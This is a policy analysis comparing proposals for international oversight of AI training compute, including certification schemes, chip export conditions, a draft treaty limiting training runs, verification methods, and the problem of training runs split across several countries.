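*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed certification plan. It proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether a country has adopted minimum standards and can enforce them. National regulators would supervise developers.

Under one possible standard, countries would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers, account for every chip they bought, and report customers training the most advanced models.

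Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. To stay certified, each member might have to write both restrictions into its own law. Punishing a country usually takes political effort, which governments tend to leave to others. This rule would make punishment automatic, so a government would have to act to prevent it. The researchers warn that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

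Proposals for international AI certification borrow much from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well countries oversee air safety but doesn't punish them. The US aviation regulator makes its own assessments against the agency's standards and can bar a failing country's airlines. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards.

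An import ban is harder to enforce on AI models than on aircraft. A file of model weights doesn't show where the developer trained the model, so a ban would depend on honest records from developers and data centers. It also wouldn't affect a developer who keeps a model in-house, which is the largest gap in existing laws. Refusing to export chips would do more about both problems because it takes effect before training starts.

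### An international agency with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more heavily on chips. The initials refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield's plan has four parts:

- Governments would regulate large training runs at home.
- An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance.
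- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.
- A partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States, would carry out the largest training runs at secure sites.

Chip access is an incentive to join each part. Belfield argues that suppliers could control this access more easily than they control nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

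The partnership would leave fewer developers with a reason to look for a haven. But Belfield designed it for frontier runs that might reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP could manage without it. Belfield also concedes that advances in distributed training would make the plan much less compelling. Google and others have since made such advances, though so far with fairly small models.

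### A treaty that limits training

The strictest proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity until developers can make it safe. Their draft treaty has these main rules:

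- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval at the site.
- Members must keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in facilities that inspectors can visit. They have 120 days to register these clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days.
- An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, can order the inspection of a suspicious site. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

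The draft's training limit is a tenth of the European threshold, and a cluster of 29,000 H100s could reach it in a day. Occasional inspections would therefore be unlikely to catch a violation in progress, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Developers in those countries could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor them, though the researchers say members could ban these rentals too.

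If a non-member still appeared to be developing superintelligence, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. That member would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and would have to stop once the coalition certified that the activity had ended, or once the host had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment.

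The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that hosted an ordinary commercial run of 10^25 FLOP might therefore expose itself to attack. The researchers justify such an attack as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and a non-member could reasonably object that training a model isn't one.

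### Why oversight of cloud providers may have to be international

A country that makes its cloud providers report large training runs may lose those customers to a neighbour. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by how much governments would gain from handling them together. Its four criteria include regulatory arbitrage, where companies choose the country with the loosest rules, and differences in countries' capacity to regulate. Oversight of compute providers is among the areas with strong benefits. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution, possibly because a supplier country can restrict chips without much help, while no government can collect reports from providers everywhere.

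The United Nations brief on verification outlines a form of shared oversight in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a very capable model. A provider would check for that notice before renting out the chips. The brief also warns that developers could get around checks on chip locations by renting chips in other jurisdictions.

Shared reporting can work without every host country, as long as more than one takes part. Suppose a developer splits a 10^26 FLOP run equally among providers in four countries, three of which report to the same body. Each provider sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the three reports name the customer's ultimate parent company, the body can add them up to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and would have good reason to ask the developer whether there was a fourth site.

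### What outsiders can learn without the host's consent

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues review ten ways of checking compliance. Five of them don't require the host's permission:

- Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared sensors can pick up heat.
- Electricity data can reveal a large, steady load.
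- Customs records can show a sudden rise in chip imports.
- Banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware.
- Employees, contractors or neighbours can report what they know.

Size largely determines whether outsiders will find a site. According to Scher and colleagues, a data center with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate one with about 10,000. They are uncertain whether a site with 1,000 would be found, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Intelligence services could therefore find a single site with 29,000 H100s, but would be less certain to find each of four sites with 7,200.

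Lower compute limits make outside detection much harder. About 290 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days while drawing less than half a megawatt, excluding cooling. Satellites would be of little use in finding a site that small, so the treaty depends mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

Electricity use gives a rough upper limit on computing. Outsiders who know that a site has H100s and that its computers draw about 9 megawatts can estimate that it could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, at the practical speed used earlier. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same power could support a larger run. Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates may reveal only large violations, and that computing spread over several smaller sites is harder to detect.

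Whistleblowers can provide information that satellites can't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An AI scheme could offer similar rewards, and the draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

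Evidence gathered from outside a country can show that it has a large cluster, and perhaps who owns it, but seldom what the chips are doing. Without the host's cooperation, other governments would have to judge the country mainly by its laws and by how it answered their questions.

### What inspections and location checks add

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start with these methods because they need permission to enter but no new technology.

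Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the servers would time the response. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. Timing from a server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip was not in China, but it might not show whether the chip was in Johor or Singapore. The method depends on keeping the key secret, so the chips would probably need better security.

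Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites work as one. They think inspectors may have to monitor even sites with around 5,000 chips.

A chip's location doesn't show whether the chip is taking part in a large run. In one solution, the operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors check the log by rerunning some of the jobs on a computer both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

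For example, a site with 7,200 H100s provides about 17 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the rest would still be enough for about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a small part of a 10^26 FLOP run, but more than twice the draft treaty's limit. Stricter limits therefore require much more thorough inspection.

Inspectors could also limit how much data flows in and out of each group of chips. A low enough limit would make split training runs inefficient but still let the chips answer users' questions in text. The limit would have to fall as low-communication training improved.

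Experts disagree about whether checks built into chips could work between rival governments. Estimates in the United Nations brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### What happens when several countries host one run

Suppose a developer divides a 100-day run equally among four countries and uses a training method that can continue when a site drops out. Any host can close its own site, but the others can take over its work. If some hosts act on day 50, and the remaining sites continue at the same speed, the run finishes as follows:

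| Hosts that close their site | Day the run finishes |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One | 117 |
| Two | 150 |
| Three | 250 |
| All four | Never |

One cooperative host delays the run by only 17 days, while three delay it by 150, which gives other governments more time to put pressure on the last host. The developer's home country could order the developer to stop the whole run, and a country hosting the central server could at least interrupt it. With methods such as DiLoCo, every site has a full copy of the unfinished model, so closing some sites doesn't destroy the model.

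Under the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, one uncertified host would keep this run's finished model out of members' markets, even if the other three hosts were certified. Each site would also exceed the suggested limit of 1,000 chips and need its own licence. The researchers add that reports from data centers would help regulators notice when a developer was splitting training among providers.

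Under Belfield's chip agreement, an uncertified host could not import additional advanced chips, but it could finish its share of a training run on the chips it already had. The agreement would therefore be better at preventing future runs than at stopping one already under way.

The draft treaty would apply directly to the sites in member states. Each quarter of the run would need 450 times as many chips as the threshold at which members must register them. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. This definition is clearer than the American rule on linked data centers, but it wouldn't help inspectors get into a site in a country that hadn't joined the treaty.

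### Sovereignty and fairness to countries with little compute

Some governments will see inspections as interference. The United Nations brief notes that even a data center's location or capacity could reveal strategic secrets. Certification reduces this problem because international auditors would examine the national regulator, so developers' technical secrets would stay in the country. The draft treaty is more intrusive, but it limits special inspections to 20 a year in each country and lets the inspected country approve the inspectors.

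A country could also refuse certification and accept the loss of trade. That would be difficult for a country like Malaysia, which relies on data centers for much of its new investment.

The fairness objection is harder to answer, because countries with little compute would have to accept limits on an industry they have barely started to build, under rules that countries with plenty of it had largely written. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would let people continue using those models but prevent newcomers from training comparable ones.

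Nuclear agreements contain a similar inequality. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty has still attracted 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, then withdrew and acquired them too. A compute agreement could have nearly universal membership and still leave enough outsiders to host a training run.

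Supporters propose to make cooperation cheaper and more rewarding. Under the certification plan, the international organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, but the government would keep the power to punish them. A small country wouldn't need to hire its own AI engineers. Aviation offers a precedent. After a 2016 safety audit of Kyrgyzstan, the aviation agency and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. Similar help would suit a host that has rules but doesn't enforce them.

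Technical help would do little to persuade a government that profits from leniency, but access to chips might. Under the draft treaty, chip sales between members would normally be approved, and Belfield's agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI. But approval doesn't guarantee supply, as Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments in November showed. A convincing offer would commit suppliers to deliver a set number of chips by a set date once a host met the conditions.

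Poorer countries would also want a say in the standards. Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI industries seats on the board, but they suggest giving the most advanced countries more influence to persuade them to join.

### Rival powers and Chinese chips

The existing nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which made nuclear inspections easier to agree on. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, because each power may suspect that inspectors will pass its companies' secrets to rivals. They suggest the certifying body might work better outside the United Nations, perhaps as an independent non-profit.

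The draft treaty instead puts the United States and China jointly in charge. Either could veto an inspection, including an inspection of its own sites or of a friendly host. To make up for this, each would run its own intelligence efforts and receive everything the coalition learned. This might reassure the two governments, but other members would have no way to force an inspection in either country.

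Withholding chips works only if no other supplier steps in. Groups of exporting countries sometimes agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell, but such a rule would constrain China only if China joined. The draft treaty includes China as a founding member. Inspectors would monitor its chip factories, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Belfield's partnership starts with the United States and its allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so it is more exposed to Chinese competition.

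China's shortage of advanced chips limits this risk for now. But a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so China could probably supply one friendly government despite its shortage if it wanted to.

### Exemptions for powerful members

Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence systems. They argue that private companies do most advanced AI development and that governments are more likely to agree on civilian rules, which they could later use as a template for military ones. A country could therefore be certified while its armed forces trained models of any size.

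*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur in the national laws it covers, as they do in the EU AI Act. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist. A host could protect a favoured project by calling it military.

The draft treaty covers military data centers, though foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them. Scher and colleagues admit that this could undermine the treaty if other members thought it unfair. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty without other members' consent, so the United States and China could agree on exemptions for themselves. Such exemptions would cover many of the developers most able to pay for a very large run.

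### What a small group could start now

The most ambitious checks are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that computing meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Chip registers, provider reports and inspections could start much sooner because they need no new hardware.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later. That would be faster than negotiating with everyone, but countries outside the group would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate.

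For chips, the group could be as small as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies respectively design most AI chips, manufacture the most advanced ones, and build the machines needed to make them. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent it from joining. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections under an agreement that includes the United States.

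These three governments could make new chip deliveries conditional on the host collecting and sharing reports of large training runs. A host could still use the chips it already had, but Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would have to decide whether to accept the condition before ordering replacements.
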